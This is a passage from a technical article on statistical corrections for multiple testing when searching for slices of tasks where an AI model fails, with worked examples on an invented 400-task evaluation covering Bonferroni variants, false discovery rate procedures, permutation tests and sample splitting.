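With 160 failures among 400 tasks, this is 0.000034 for 11 tasks and 0.000013 for 12. To get below 0.000025, a slice therefore needs at least 12 tasks, all failed. (It needs 13 if the analyst doubles the p-value for a two-tailed test, as *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) does.)

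The statistician Robert Tarone realised that the correction need not count slices that cannot reach the significance threshold. These slices cannot produce false reports, so they add nothing to the sum in the Bonferroni proof. Leaving them out lowers the count and loosens the threshold. The looser threshold may bring some of them back within reach, so the analyst has to find a threshold that is consistent with the number of slices able to reach it.

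Suppose 1,300 of the 2,036 slices have at least 12 tasks and another 40 have exactly 11. Dividing 0.05 by 1,300 gives a threshold of 0.000038. An 11-task slice can reach that threshold, so those 40 must be counted too. Dividing by 1,340 gives 0.000037, which 11-task slices can still reach but 10-task slices, whose smallest possible p-value is 0.000088, cannot. The correct divisor is therefore 1,340. Using it instead of 2,036 lowers the required gap for a 100-task slice from 23.9 points to 23.3.

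Untestable slices can validly be dropped from the family after seeing the data because the smallest possible p-value depends only on the size of the slice and the total number of failures, which Fisher's test already holds fixed. Llinares, Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2014) point out in *Identifying Higher-order Combinations of Binary Features* that discarding these slices leaves the distribution of the remaining tests unchanged.

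The saving matters more when analysts search combinations of any length. Counting only features that are present, 12 features have 4,095 combinations and 100 features have about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many to list. LAMP (the Limitless Arity Multiple testing Procedure), which Terada and colleagues developed to look for combinations of gene-regulating motifs, finds the testable ones without listing the rest. Since larger slices have smaller minimum p-values, "testable" just means "at least σ tasks", for some size σ. Algorithms for finding items that shoppers often buy together can list all the combinations that meet such a minimum. LAMP then works as follows:

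1. Start with a large σ and list every combination that occurs in at least σ tasks.
2. Lower σ by one and repeat, until the list has more than α/Ψ(σ) combinations. At that point there are too many for slices of σ tasks to be testable.
3. Go back up one step and test the combinations on that list, using α divided by their number as the threshold.

On a dataset of 3,279 internet advertisements with 1,554 features, Llinares and colleagues found that only combinations occurring at least 13 times needed testing. They also sped up the search by starting from small minimum counts and abandoning each list of combinations as soon as it grew too long. Their version was at least ten times faster than the original in 17 of 18 test cases. They warn that when the final minimum count is large, there are so many testable combinations that the correction is almost the same as plain Bonferroni. *Efficient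 Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* (2024) also describes LAMP as only a partial answer to the low power of these corrections.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

An analyst who can tolerate some false leads can control the false discovery rate instead. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest rank k at which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m and reports the k candidates with the smallest p-values. Holm's procedure starts with the strongest candidate and stops at the first one that misses its threshold, whereas this procedure can still report such a candidate if a later one passes.

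The reasoning is that if the analyst tests m candidates and reports every one with a p-value of t or less, chance produces at most mt false reports on average. When t = αk/m, this limit is αk, which is a share α of a list of k reports.

The winning pair has the smallest p-value in the invented search, 0.00097, but the threshold at rank 1 is the Bonferroni threshold of 0.000025. The pair can therefore make the list only if many other candidates also have small p-values. For example, it would make the list if 100 candidates had p-values of 0.00245 or less, whereas chance alone would produce about five.

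### How much dependence the procedure allows

When the p-values are independent, the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of candidates whose null hypotheses are true. The same bound holds under a weaker condition, positive regression dependence, which roughly means that a high p-value for one true null hypothesis never makes low p-values elsewhere more likely.

Slices meet neither condition. If nothing is related to failure, the gap of a 50-task slice has a correlation of 0.65 with the gap of a 100-task slice that contains it. Two 100-task slices with no tasks in common have a correlation of −0.33, because the total number of failures is fixed and more failures in one slice leave fewer for the other. The invented search also tests for gaps in both directions, so a two-sided p-value can be small because of a gap in either direction.

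For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the procedure would still control the false discovery rate for two-sided tests on correlated normal data. Dobriban (2026) disproved this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using a counterexample that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found in about 90 minutes. In that example, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and a shared random factor pushes their test statistics one way and those of the real effects the other way. At a nominal level of 0.01, the false discovery rate exceeds 0.0104.

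That excess is tiny, but it can be larger. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) constructs cases where the procedure, run at a nominal 5%, has a false discovery rate of about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves an upper limit that does not grow with the number of tests. At a nominal 5%, that limit is about 41% for two-sided tests, so known results place the worst case for these tests somewhere between about 6.3% and 41%.

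The false share of a list can also vary widely around its average. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of them with true null hypotheses, at a nominal level of 10%. With independent tests, the false share averaged 9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With typical correlations of about 0.1, the average was still 9%, but the standard deviation rose to 5.2 points. An analyst usually has only one list, and it could easily be 15% false. Sun's theory covers weak correlation and searches where a sizeable share of candidates is significant. Neither condition is likely in a search through nested slices.

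For a guarantee under any dependence, the analyst can use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which runs the same steps with α divided by

$$H_m = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}.$$

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides the target false discovery rate by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of candidates. For 2,036 candidates this sum is about 8.2, so a 5% guarantee requires working at 0.61%. The threshold at rank 1 is then 0.000003, stricter than Bonferroni's 0.000025, and the procedure becomes more lenient than Bonferroni's only from rank 9 onwards. An analyst who expects one or two real explanations among thousands of candidates would do better with Holm's procedure, which also gives a stronger guarantee.

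The Benjamini–Yekutieli penalty is much smaller for short lists; for five slices, the divisor is 2.3. Siegl and colleagues use this correction by default in SubROC, but only on slices that their search selected using separate data.

E-values can also control the false discovery rate under any dependence. An e-value is a statistic whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the null. In simulations with regression models, Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026, *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*) found that e-values had slightly less power than Benjamini–Yekutieli unless the family was large. They think e-values are mainly useful for combining evidence across hypotheses or datasets.

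### Testing candidates in sequence

All of these procedures require the analyst to know the number of candidates before reporting any results. Chung and colleagues chose alpha-investing for Slice Finder because it does not need this number. The analyst starts with some alpha-wealth, for example 0.05, and decides before each test how much of it to risk. A test at level a reduces the alpha-wealth by a/(1 − a) if the result is not significant and increases it, typically by 0.05, if the result is significant.

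This controls a variant of the false discovery rate called the marginal false discovery rate, which divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio:

$$\frac{E[V]}{E[R] + 1 - \alpha} \le \alpha.$$

Chung and colleagues leave out the 1 − α, but the guarantee needs it. Under the complete null, V equals R, so the ratio would be 1 without the constant. With it, the inequality implies that the expected number of false reports under the complete null is at most α.

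The order of testing matters a great deal. Testing the 12 single features first, at 0.004 each, would use up 0.048 of the budget if none were significant, leaving 0.002 for all 2,024 combinations. The winning pair, with a p-value of 0.00097, would then be significant only if it were tested early among the combinations. One significant single feature, however, would restore the budget.

Slice Finder tests slices in order of fewest conditions, then largest size. It risks its entire wealth on each test because it assumes that the real problems turn up early. Under the accounting above, one non-significant result therefore ends the search.

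Alpha-investing also requires each p-value to be valid given the results of the earlier tests. Fresh tasks for each test would ensure this, but slices of the same 400 tasks do not. If the slice "needs more than three steps" has narrowly missed its threshold, a slice inside it is more likely than usual to have a small p-value, even if neither slice is related to failure.

### Filtering the list and counting overlapping slices

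Analysts rarely present the complete list that a false discovery rate guarantee covers. They remove near-duplicates, or keep only the most specific version of each finding. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, give a small example in which keeping only the most specific findings raises the share of false findings from one in six to one in three. Specific findings are more informative but also more often false, so selecting them raises that share.

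This problem is severe in a search through slices because the slices overlap. In the invented evaluation, 242 of the pairs and triples lie inside the slice of tasks that need more than three steps. If step count affects failure, many of those 242 will have real gaps too, and each counts as a true finding.

Suppose Benjamini–Hochberg returns 60 slices at the 5% level. Of these, 57 are the multi-step slice and combinations inside it, and three are unrelated to failure, so the false share is 5%, as intended. A colleague who reads the list will sensibly merge the 57 into one explanation, leaving four explanations, of which three are false. The duplicates also made it easier for the false findings to pass the p-value threshold, which rises with the length of the list. For a list of 60 it is 0.0015, which is 60 times the threshold for a list of one.

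Familywise control does not have this weakness. If a list has a 95% chance of containing no false explanations, any shorter version of it has at least that chance. An analyst who plans to merge or prune the findings can therefore use Holm's procedure and filter freely afterwards. The number of surviving slices may still exceed the number of separate causes, since one cause can account for dozens of slices.

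Katsevich and colleagues also propose Focused BH, which controls the false discovery rate. The analyst chooses the filter in advance and, for each possible threshold t, estimates the share of false findings as mt divided by the number of findings left after filtering. The procedure uses the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below the target. In the example, mt is 3 and four explanations remain, so the estimate is 75% and the threshold must be lower.

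The proofs for Focused BH require either independent p-values or positive regression dependence. With dependent p-values, they also require that adding a finding never shrinks the filtered list. Keeping only the most specific findings meets this requirement when the candidates form a tree. Slices do not form a tree, because "multi-step with a table" lies inside both "multi-step" and "with a table", so reporting it would remove two broader findings and add only one. For cases like this, Katsevich and colleagues provide a more conservative variant that allows any filter and any dependence.

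## Permutation tests that use the largest gap found

Unlike Bonferroni's correction, a permutation test accounts for overlap among the candidates. It measures how strong the winning candidate tends to be when no feature is related to failure. The analyst shuffles the outcomes across the tasks, which leaves only accidental links between features and failures, and runs the search again. By repeating this thousands of times, the analyst can estimate how often chance alone produces a winner as strong as the real one.

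Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described this method in a 1993 book on resampling. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (Halle and Langaas, 2016) applies it to data with the same layout as evaluation data, with one outcome per person and many genetic markers that might explain it.

### The Westfall–Young procedure

In the invented evaluation of 400 tasks, the procedure has five steps:

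1. Compute z for each of the 2,036 candidates on the real outcomes.
2. Shuffle the 400 outcomes across the tasks, leaving every feature column in place.
3. Recompute z for every candidate and record only the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example B = 9,999.
5. Compare each z from step 1 with the list of B maxima.

The adjusted p-value of candidate j is

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \max_k |z_k^{(b)}| \ge |z_j|\}}{B+1},$$

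where z<sub>k</sub><sup>(b)</sup> is the statistic of candidate k in shuffle b. The analyst reports the candidates whose adjusted p-value is at most α. No further correction is necessary, because each observed z has already competed with the best of 2,036.

Suppose the largest z reaches 3.3 in 5,899 of the 9,999 shuffles. The winning pair's adjusted p-value is then 5,900/10,000, or 0.59, so a search through meaningless features would find something this strong more than half the time. Suppose also that 5% of the maxima exceed 4.1. A 100-task slice would then need a gap of 23.2 points to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 23.9 under Bonferroni.

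That saving is small, even though the slices overlap heavily, because overlapping slices rarely have extreme gaps at the same time. In the earlier example, a 50-task slice inside a 100-task slice, the correlation was 0.65. At that correlation, when one slice's z exceeds 2, the other's also does about 30% of the time. With a cutoff of 4, this falls to about 5%. The saving is larger when a family contains near-copies, such as slices that use five different cutoffs for step count, or several wordings of the same idea proposed by a language model.

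Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, proved that no other single cutoff does better than this procedure's in large families where the tests fall into independent blocks and few null hypotheses are false. If the 2,036 candidates formed 200 independent blocks of identical columns, for example, the threshold would be about 0.05/200, ten times Bonferroni's. Slices do not form independent blocks, so the theorem does not apply directly to them.

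### Why the formula adds one

The real arrangement of outcomes is one that shuffling could have produced, so it belongs in the count. Without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, a p-value could be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, where each gene's p-value is the share of shuffles that matched or beat its observed statistic. Even if no gene matters, about 30 genes will beat every shuffle and get a p-value of zero, which passes any correction for multiple testing.

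Siegl and colleagues use that formula in SubROC. They compare each slice with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and divide by 1,000, so a slice that beats all of them gets a p-value of zero. In a list of 100 slices, that p-value would pass the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, whose threshold at rank 1 is about 0.0001. Adding one to the numerator and denominator gives 1/1,001, which would not pass.

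For a single maximum test the difference is slight. With 1,000 shuffles, leaving out the ones raises a 5% error rate to 5.1%.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is valid when the analyst draws shuffles at random instead of listing them all. The draws must come from the full set of permitted shuffles, so the guarantee is lost if the analyst keeps only those that spread the failures evenly across features.

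With B shuffles, every p-value is a multiple of 1/(B + 1), as *permApprox* (2026) points out. Computing a separate permutation p-value for each of the 2,036 candidates and then applying Bonferroni would therefore require at least 40,719 shuffles before any candidate could pass. The maximum test needs far fewer. Halle and Langaas cite advice that 1,000 shuffles usually suffice at the 5% level, however many candidates there are. More shuffles make borderline results more stable, reducing the standard error of an adjusted p-value near 0.05 from about 0.007 with 999 shuffles to 0.002 with 9,999.

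### An example with eight tasks

With very few tasks, an analyst can list every arrangement by hand. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks and fails tasks 1 to 4. The only feature tested is "includes a table", and exactly those four tasks have it, so the gap is 100 points. Four failures can fall on eight tasks in 70 ways. Only two of these produce a gap of 100 points in either direction, one where the model fails all the table tasks and one where it fails all the others. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 0.029. The formula gives the same answer, because one of the 69 other arrangements matches the observed gap and (1 + 1)/(69 + 1) = 2/70.

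Now the analyst adds a second column, "contains rows and columns", which marks the same four tasks. The two gaps are equal in every arrangement, so the largest gap does not change and the adjusted p-value stays at 2/70. A Bonferroni correction for the two columns would give 4/70.

Suppose the second feature is instead "needs more than three steps", which marks tasks 1, 2, 5 and 6. Its gap is zero, since the model fails two of those four tasks and two of the others. It still affects the result, because its gap would have been 100 points if the model had failed exactly those four tasks or exactly the other four.

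| Features searched | Arrangements with a gap of 100 points | Adjusted p-value for "includes a table" | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Includes a table" | 2 of 70 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| The same, plus a copy | 2 of 70 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| The same, plus an unrelated balanced feature | 4 of 70 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In the last row the two methods agree exactly. Bonferroni adds up each feature's chance of showing a gap of 100 points, and no arrangement gives both features a gap that large, so none is counted twice.

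The analyst has to use the same shuffles for every candidate. If the analyst shuffled the two identical columns separately, they would no longer be copies, and the adjusted p-value would be 0.056, almost the Bonferroni value. Repantis and colleagues note that shuffling properties separately does not preserve which ones occur together. For their maximum test, they instead shuffled the errors 499,999 times and used each shuffle for every property.

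### Rerunning the whole search

After each shuffle of the outcomes, the analyst has to repeat every step of the search that found the largest gap. Recomputing only the gap for the original winning pair gives the uncorrected p-value of about 0.001 again.

The same applies to any step that uses the outcomes. If the analyst tried five cutoffs for step count and kept the strongest, they must try all five on every shuffle. If the search combined only the ten strongest single features, the analyst must pick the ten strongest from the shuffled data each time. A rule that does not depend on the outcomes, such as a minimum slice size, does not need to be rerun.

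This requirement makes some searches impractical. If a language model proposed the candidates after reading the failed tasks, the analyst would have to show it thousands of batches of falsely labelled failures and collect new proposals each time. Searching a fixed list takes much less computation. Slice sizes never change, so each shuffle only requires recounting the failures in each slice. For 2,036 candidates and 9,999 shuffles, that is about 20 million counts, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly. Searches through combinations of any length are harder. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) describes the simple version of the method, which recomputes every pattern for each shuffle, as extremely demanding.

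### Why to divide each gap by its standard error

Comparing raw gaps instead of z would also control the error rate, but it would miss most real gaps in large slices. With 160 failures among 400 tasks, the standard error of the gap under chance is about 11.2 points for a 20-task slice and 4.9 points for a 200-task slice, so the largest raw gap in a shuffle will usually come from one of the small slices.

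Suppose the family has 100 slices of 20 tasks and one of 200 tasks. The raw-gap cutoff would be about 39 points, roughly what the small slices need. The large slice would have to clear the same cutoff, which is eight of its own standard errors. If the analyst first divides each gap by its standard error (studentising), the cutoff is a z of about 3.5 for every slice, and the large slice needs a gap of only 17 points.

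Studentising doesn't always make the statistics comparable. Mrkvička, Kuronen and Myllymäki (2026), in *A Formal Graphical Inference Framework for Combining Effect Size with Statistical Significance*, analysed how national income relates to population growth in 112 countries over several decades. They used F statistics, which divide by an estimate of the noise, but the values that chance could produce still varied about fourfold across the tests. They found one significant result with a single cutoff for all the tests, and 22 with a step-down method that used a separate cutoff for each test.

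Small slices can cause the same problem in an evaluation. The 10-task slice from earlier had a z of 5.1, which overstates the evidence, since its p-value from Fisher's exact test was 0.0008. A few such slices can raise the cutoff for every other candidate. Converting each gap to a p-value with Fisher's test, and recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest z, fixes this. Slices too small to reach a low p-value then no longer affect the cutoff, as in Tarone's correction.

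The analyst should calculate those p-values from Fisher's formula rather than estimate them from the shuffles. With 999 shuffles, the lowest p-value a candidate can get is 1/1,000, and each candidate gets it in at least one arrangement. If the 2,036 candidates were independent, about 87% of arrangements would give at least one candidate that p-value, so even a perfect explanation would have an adjusted p-value of about 0.87.

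### Naming individual explanations

If no candidate is related to failure (the complete null) and the tasks are independent, every arrangement of the outcomes is equally likely, and the chance of a false report is at most α. Statisticians call this weak control because it covers only the complete null. On its own, it lets the analyst conclude that at least one candidate is related to failure, but not which one.

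To name individual candidates, the analyst needs strong control, which means the error rate must stay at or below α whichever null hypotheses are true. Suppose that step count affects failure and the other features do not. Shuffling removes the effect of step count, so the analyst has to know whether the unrelated features behave the same way in the shuffled data as in the real data.

Westfall and Young's answer is a condition called subset pivotality. It holds if the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses is the same whether the other null hypotheses are true or false. Shuffling makes every null hypothesis true, but under this condition it still gives the right cutoff for the hypotheses that are true in the real data. Halle and Langaas argue that their tests meet the condition because the statistic for one marker does not depend on the other markers. Meinshausen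 and colleagues say that tests using only the outcome and one feature also meet it.

In a search through slices, the condition can still fail when two features are each unrelated to failure but their combination is not. *Covariance Correction for Permutation Statistics in Multiple Testing Problems* (Munko and Sattler, 2026) gives formulas for the correlations that shuffling produces when an analyst compares group averages. The formulas can be applied here with failed and solved tasks as the two groups. In the real data, the correlation between two gaps depends on how much the features overlap among failed tasks, weighted by the success rate, and among solved tasks, weighted by the failure rate, and shuffling swaps these two weights.

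Shuffling can misrepresent the correlation between gaps when failures are rare, but not when the model fails half the tasks. Suppose a model fails 5% of tasks, and two features always occur together in solved tasks but independently in failed ones. Their gaps have a correlation of about 0.95 in the shuffles but about 0.05 in the real data. The procedure therefore treats them as nearly one candidate and sets the cutoff too low, which raises the chance of a false report for these two features from 5% to about 7%. Studentising does not help, because it corrects the spread of each statistic but not the correlation between them. Munko and Sattler propose transforming the shuffled statistics so that their covariance matches an estimate from the real data, which is valid in large samples.

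Closed testing also gives strong control. For each set of candidates, the analyst uses a valid test of the hypothesis that no member is related to failure, and reports a candidate only if every set containing it is rejected. Twelve features form 4,095 sets, and 2,036 candidates form a number of sets with 613 digits. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* explains that the maximum statistic makes most of these tests unnecessary. The strongest candidate overall is also the strongest in every smaller set that contains it, and a smaller set never has a higher cutoff. If the strongest candidate exceeds the cutoff for the whole family, it therefore exceeds the cutoff for each of those sets.

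This shortcut leads to a step-down version of the procedure, which Romano and Wolf, in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, describe in general form:

1. Compare the strongest candidate with the maxima over the whole family. If it fails, report nothing.
2. If it passes, report it and remove it from the family.
3. Compare the next strongest with the maxima over the remaining candidates, using the same shuffles.
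4. Continue until a candidate fails.

The argument is the same as for Holm's procedure. At the first false report, all the unrelated candidates are still in the family, so the cutoff is at least as high as it would be for those candidates alone. A false report therefore requires the strongest unrelated candidate to exceed the 5% cutoff for the unrelated candidates, which happens at most 5% of the time if the shuffles reproduce how those candidates behave together. Romano and Wolf show that the shuffles do this if the candidates are jointly unrelated to the outcome, meaning that no combination of them matters either.

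The gain in power is usually small, as with Holm's method. For 12 independent features, the cutoff for z falls from 2.86 to 2.83 after one rejection. If the analyst doubts that the individually unrelated features are also jointly unrelated, Holm's method is safer because it requires only that each p-value be valid.

### Shuffling within strata and by cluster

Shuffling any outcome onto any task assumes that the outcomes are exchangeable. This assumption fails when tasks come in clusters or when the analyst wants to hold another feature fixed. The general requirement, which Romano and Wolf call the randomisation hypothesis, is that the rearrangements leave the distribution of the data unchanged under the null hypothesis. The analyst can often meet this requirement by allowing fewer rearrangements.

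In the earlier example, the model failed 49 of the 100 legal tasks and 40% of all tasks. Shuffling outcomes across all tasks puts an average of 40 failures on the legal tasks, and 49 is 2.1 standard errors above that average. However, legal tasks were no harder than others of the same length. To test the conditional null hypothesis, the analyst shuffles outcomes separately within the 200 short tasks and the 200 long ones, which are called strata. These shuffles put an average of 5 failures on the short legal tasks and 44 on the long ones, for a total of 49, the same number the model failed.

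The statistic has to change too. Shuffling within strata produces an average raw gap of 12 points for legal tasks, so a raw gap of 12 is no longer surprising, while a gap of zero would be. The analyst should subtract the expected number of failures from the observed number in each stratum, add up the differences and divide the sum by its standard deviation, which is about 3.9 failures here. The result for legal tasks is zero.

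After stratifying by length, the analyst can no longer test length itself, because the length gap is the same in every shuffle. Any stratum where the model fails every item or none contributes no information.

Ignoring an influential variable can also hide real findings. In simulations, Halle and Langaas generated yes/no outcomes for 400 people that depended strongly on one background variable but on none of 100 markers. Their statistics adjusted for the variable, but they shuffled the raw outcomes. The familywise error rate was 0.6% instead of 5%, which means the cutoff was far too high. This was probably because the shuffled outcomes still contained variation that the statistics were supposed to have removed.

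When tasks are clustered, the analyst shuffles whole clusters. If an evaluation has 100 documents with four tasks each, the four outcomes for one document move together to another document. The same shuffles work for every candidate, including features that vary within a document. If documents have different numbers of tasks, the analyst can swap outcomes only between documents with the same number. Likewise, if a task is run several times or used to test several models, all its outcomes move together.

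Suppose the eight tasks in the earlier example came from four documents with two tasks each, and the model failed both tasks for two documents and solved all the rest. Two of the six ways to choose two documents out of four give a gap of 100 points, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33, compared with 2/70 for eight independent tasks. This is the smallest p-value that four such documents can give, so no result from them could be significant.

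### Flipping signs instead of shuffling

Some variables, such as a difficulty score estimated from other models' results, don't divide neatly into strata. An analyst can cut the scores into bands, but difficulty still varies within each band. Sign-flipping score tests don't require bands. *Permutation-based multiple testing when fitting many generalized linear models* (De Santis, Goeman and colleagues, 2024) combines these tests with the maximum statistic.

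First, the analyst fits a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts each task's chance of failure from the variables to hold fixed. The analyst also predicts from those variables how likely the task is to have the feature. Each task then contributes

$$\nu_{ij} = (x_{ij} - \hat x_{ij})(y_i - \hat p_i)$$

to the score for feature j. Here y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model failed task i, p̂<sub>i</sub> is its predicted chance of failure, x<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the task has the feature, and x̂<sub>ij</sub> is the predicted chance that it does. In the legal example, long tasks have a 55% chance of failure and a 40% chance of being legal. A long legal task that the model failed contributes 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and one it solved contributes 0.6 × (−0.55) = −0.33. Over all 400 tasks, the contributions add up to zero.

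If the feature adds nothing to the fixed variables, each contribution averages zero, and flipping its sign does not change the variance of the total. The analyst therefore flips the sign of each task's contribution at random, adds up the contributions again and divides by the standard error. All candidates share the same flips, which preserves the correlations between them. As with shuffling, the analyst then records the largest statistic for each set of flips and compares the observed scores with those maxima.

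De Santis and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches the intended level as the number of observations grows, even if the model's variances are wrong. Their proof covers many outcomes tested against one feature, but it should carry over to one outcome and many features because it relies on sign flips preserving the joint pattern of each observation's contributions. When tasks are clustered by document, the analyst can flip all of a document's contributions together.

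They also ran simulations with 1,000 yes/no outcomes, 20% of which had a real effect, and compared sign-flipping with standard tests corrected by Holm's procedure. It kept the familywise error rate close to the target and had the most power, especially when outcomes were strongly correlated. The likelihood ratio test, a common choice for logistic regression, produced too many false reports when correlations were low.

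Halle and Langaas earlier proposed a related method that adjusts the outcomes for the background variable and then shuffles the residuals. In the simulation where plain shuffling had an error rate of 0.6%, this method's error rate was 3.2%.

Sign-flipping is only approximate in small samples, and the score for a slice of 12 tasks depends mostly on the contributions of those 12 tasks. An analyst who uses sign-flipping should therefore set a large minimum slice size before the search.

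## Searching on one part of the data and testing on another

Sample splitting works with any search. The analyst divides the tasks at random into two parts, searches one part freely, and tests the best few candidates on the other part, the holdout. Guo and Shah (2023) call this "hunt and test" in *Rank-transformed subsampling*. Unlike a permutation test, it can correct for a search that is too informal for a computer to rerun, for example when an analyst reads transcripts, draws a few plots and follows hunches.

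### Why the search can take any form

Let ĵ be the candidate that the search picks, and suppose that the outcomes in the holdout are independent of those in the search part. If ĵ is unrelated to failure, then for any threshold t,

$$P\left(p_{\hat\jmath} \le t \mid \text{outcomes in the search part}\right) \le t,$$

where the p-value comes from the holdout alone. Given the search outcomes, ĵ is a fixed candidate, and the holdout behaves as if the analyst had named ĵ in advance. It does not matter how the analyst found ĵ. Rinaldo, Wasserman and G’Sell (2019), in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting for High-Dimensional, Assumption-Lean Inference*, want a guarantee this general because real analyses involve plotting, removing outliers and choosing among competing models, and unconscious bias can enter at any step that the theory does not cover. They quote the statistician Barnard, who called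 splitting "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics".

The correction is smaller for the same reason. The family of tests includes only the candidates carried forward from the search, so five candidates need a correction for five tests instead of 2,036. This holds even if a language model suggested the five after reading failures from the search part.

Before the test, the analyst can look at the holdout's features but not its outcomes, for example to check that it has enough tasks from each slice. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated datasets of 200 observations and found that a random split sometimes put none of a selected group's observations in the holdout, which then had no information about that group.

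### Splitting the invented evaluation

Suppose the analyst searches 200 of the 400 tasks and tests on the other 200, and the winning pair (multi-step tasks with a table) splits evenly between the two halves. In each half, the model fails 27 of the 50 tasks in the slice and 53 of the other 150, a gap of 18.7 percentage points.

In the search half, the gap has a z of 2.3. About 40 of 2,036 unrelated candidates would do at least as well by chance, so the pair would probably not be among the five strongest. The analyst still tests it in the other half, along with four others, because the transcripts show the model misreading table rows late in long solutions. Sample splitting allows the analyst to use this kind of judgement when choosing what to test.

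In the holdout, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{150}\right)} = 0.08,$$

or 8 points, against 5.7 points on all 400 tasks. The z is again 2.3 and the p-value is 0.02. With five candidates the threshold is 0.01, so the pair fails. Since the search half fixed the direction of the gap, the analyst could have planned a one-sided test. That would halve the p-value to 0.0098, just under the threshold, but Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.016, which fails.

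If the analyst had written 400 fresh tasks and the gap had held, z would be 3.3 and the p-value 0.001, which passes easily. The gap a slice needs depends on how many candidates the analyst carries forward and how many tasks are left for testing:

| Candidates carried forward | Smallest gap that passes, 200 holdout tasks | Smallest gap that passes, 400 fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 points | 11.1 points |
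| 5 | 20.6 points | 14.6 points |
| 10 | 22.5 points | 15.9 points |
| 20 | 24.2 points | 17.1 points |

The table assumes a two-sided test and a slice containing a quarter of the tasks. The pair would have passed if it had been the only candidate carried forward. With 20 candidates, the gap needed to pass on the 200-task holdout is larger than the 23.9 points needed on the full data with a Bonferroni correction for all 2,036 candidates. Correcting for the whole family can therefore sometimes detect smaller gaps than splitting the data.

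The parts do not have to be equal. If the analyst searched 100 tasks and tested on 300, a gap of 18.7 points in the holdout would have a z of 2.9 and pass with five candidates. But the same gap in the search part would have a z of only 1.65, so the analyst might miss it.

### How information leaks into the holdout

Splitting loses its guarantee if the holdout outcomes influence the search. This can easily happen by accident.

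Choices the analyst made on all the data before splitting it, such as the cutoff for the number of steps, which tasks to exclude as faulty or which scoring rule to use, can invalidate the test if they depended on the outcomes. Suppose the analyst picks the strongest of 12 independent features using all 400 tasks and then tests it on half of them. If none of the features is related to failure, the test will be significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time. A cutoff at the median number of steps would be harmless, because it does not depend on the outcomes.

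Related tasks may also fall on both sides of the split. If the evaluation has four tasks about each document and two of them land in each half, a document that the model misreads will produce failures in both. With the clustering in the earlier example, the gap for an unrelated slice of whole documents would have a correlation of about 0.7 between the halves, so most gaps found by chance in the search would appear to replicate. Clustered standard errors do not fix this, because the halves are still not independent. The analyst has to assign whole documents to one side or the other. Balancing the halves on failure rate or subject is no substitute, because stratification does not change which units must be independent (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026).

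*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of the data used to train language models, splits its examples into odd and even rows and keeps effects that have the same sign in both halves. It acknowledges that examples sharing topics, templates or sources may overstate the evidence. If rows from one source are stored together, an odd–even split puts that source in both halves. Even when the halves are independent, the signs for an unrelated candidate will match half the time, so this check can filter a list of candidates but does not replace a test.

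An analyst whose candidates fail can't get a fresh test by drawing new random splits until one works. Each new holdout contains tasks from the old one, and stopping at the first success raises the chance of a false positive. Even for a single unrelated feature named in advance, the chance that at least one of five random holdouts gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 18%.

Finally, the analyst may already know something about the holdout. They may have read every transcript, used features suggested by a language model that had seen all the failures, or taken the idea from a published analysis of the same benchmark. Calling half the tasks a holdout afterwards does not fix this. *Model validation in machine learning* similarly treats data used to decide when to stop training a network as development data, even if it is called something else.

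### One split is a lottery

The conclusion can also depend on which tasks happen to be in the holdout. When the slice splits evenly, the winning pair's z statistics in the two halves add up to about 4.7, whichever tasks go in each half. That is √2 times the pair's z of 3.3 on all the tasks. A split that makes the pair look stronger in the search half therefore makes it look weaker in the holdout.

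If the analyst carried the pair forward regardless of the split, its holdout z would fall between 0.9 and 3.7 in 95% of random splits, giving uncorrected p-values from 0.34 to 0.0002. About 37% of splits would produce a significant result after correcting for five candidates, so two analysts who each split the same 400 tasks at random would disagree about significance almost half the time. Guo and Shah find that such reversals are most likely when an effect is neither very weak nor very strong. Publishing the random seed lets others reproduce the calculation, but Guo and Shah question whether a result that depends on one seed counts as replicable.

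Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this a "p-value lottery". Their remedy is to split many times:

1. Split the tasks at random, search one half and carry some candidates forward.
2. Test those candidates on the other half and multiply each p-value by the number carried forward.
3. Give every other candidate a p-value of 1.
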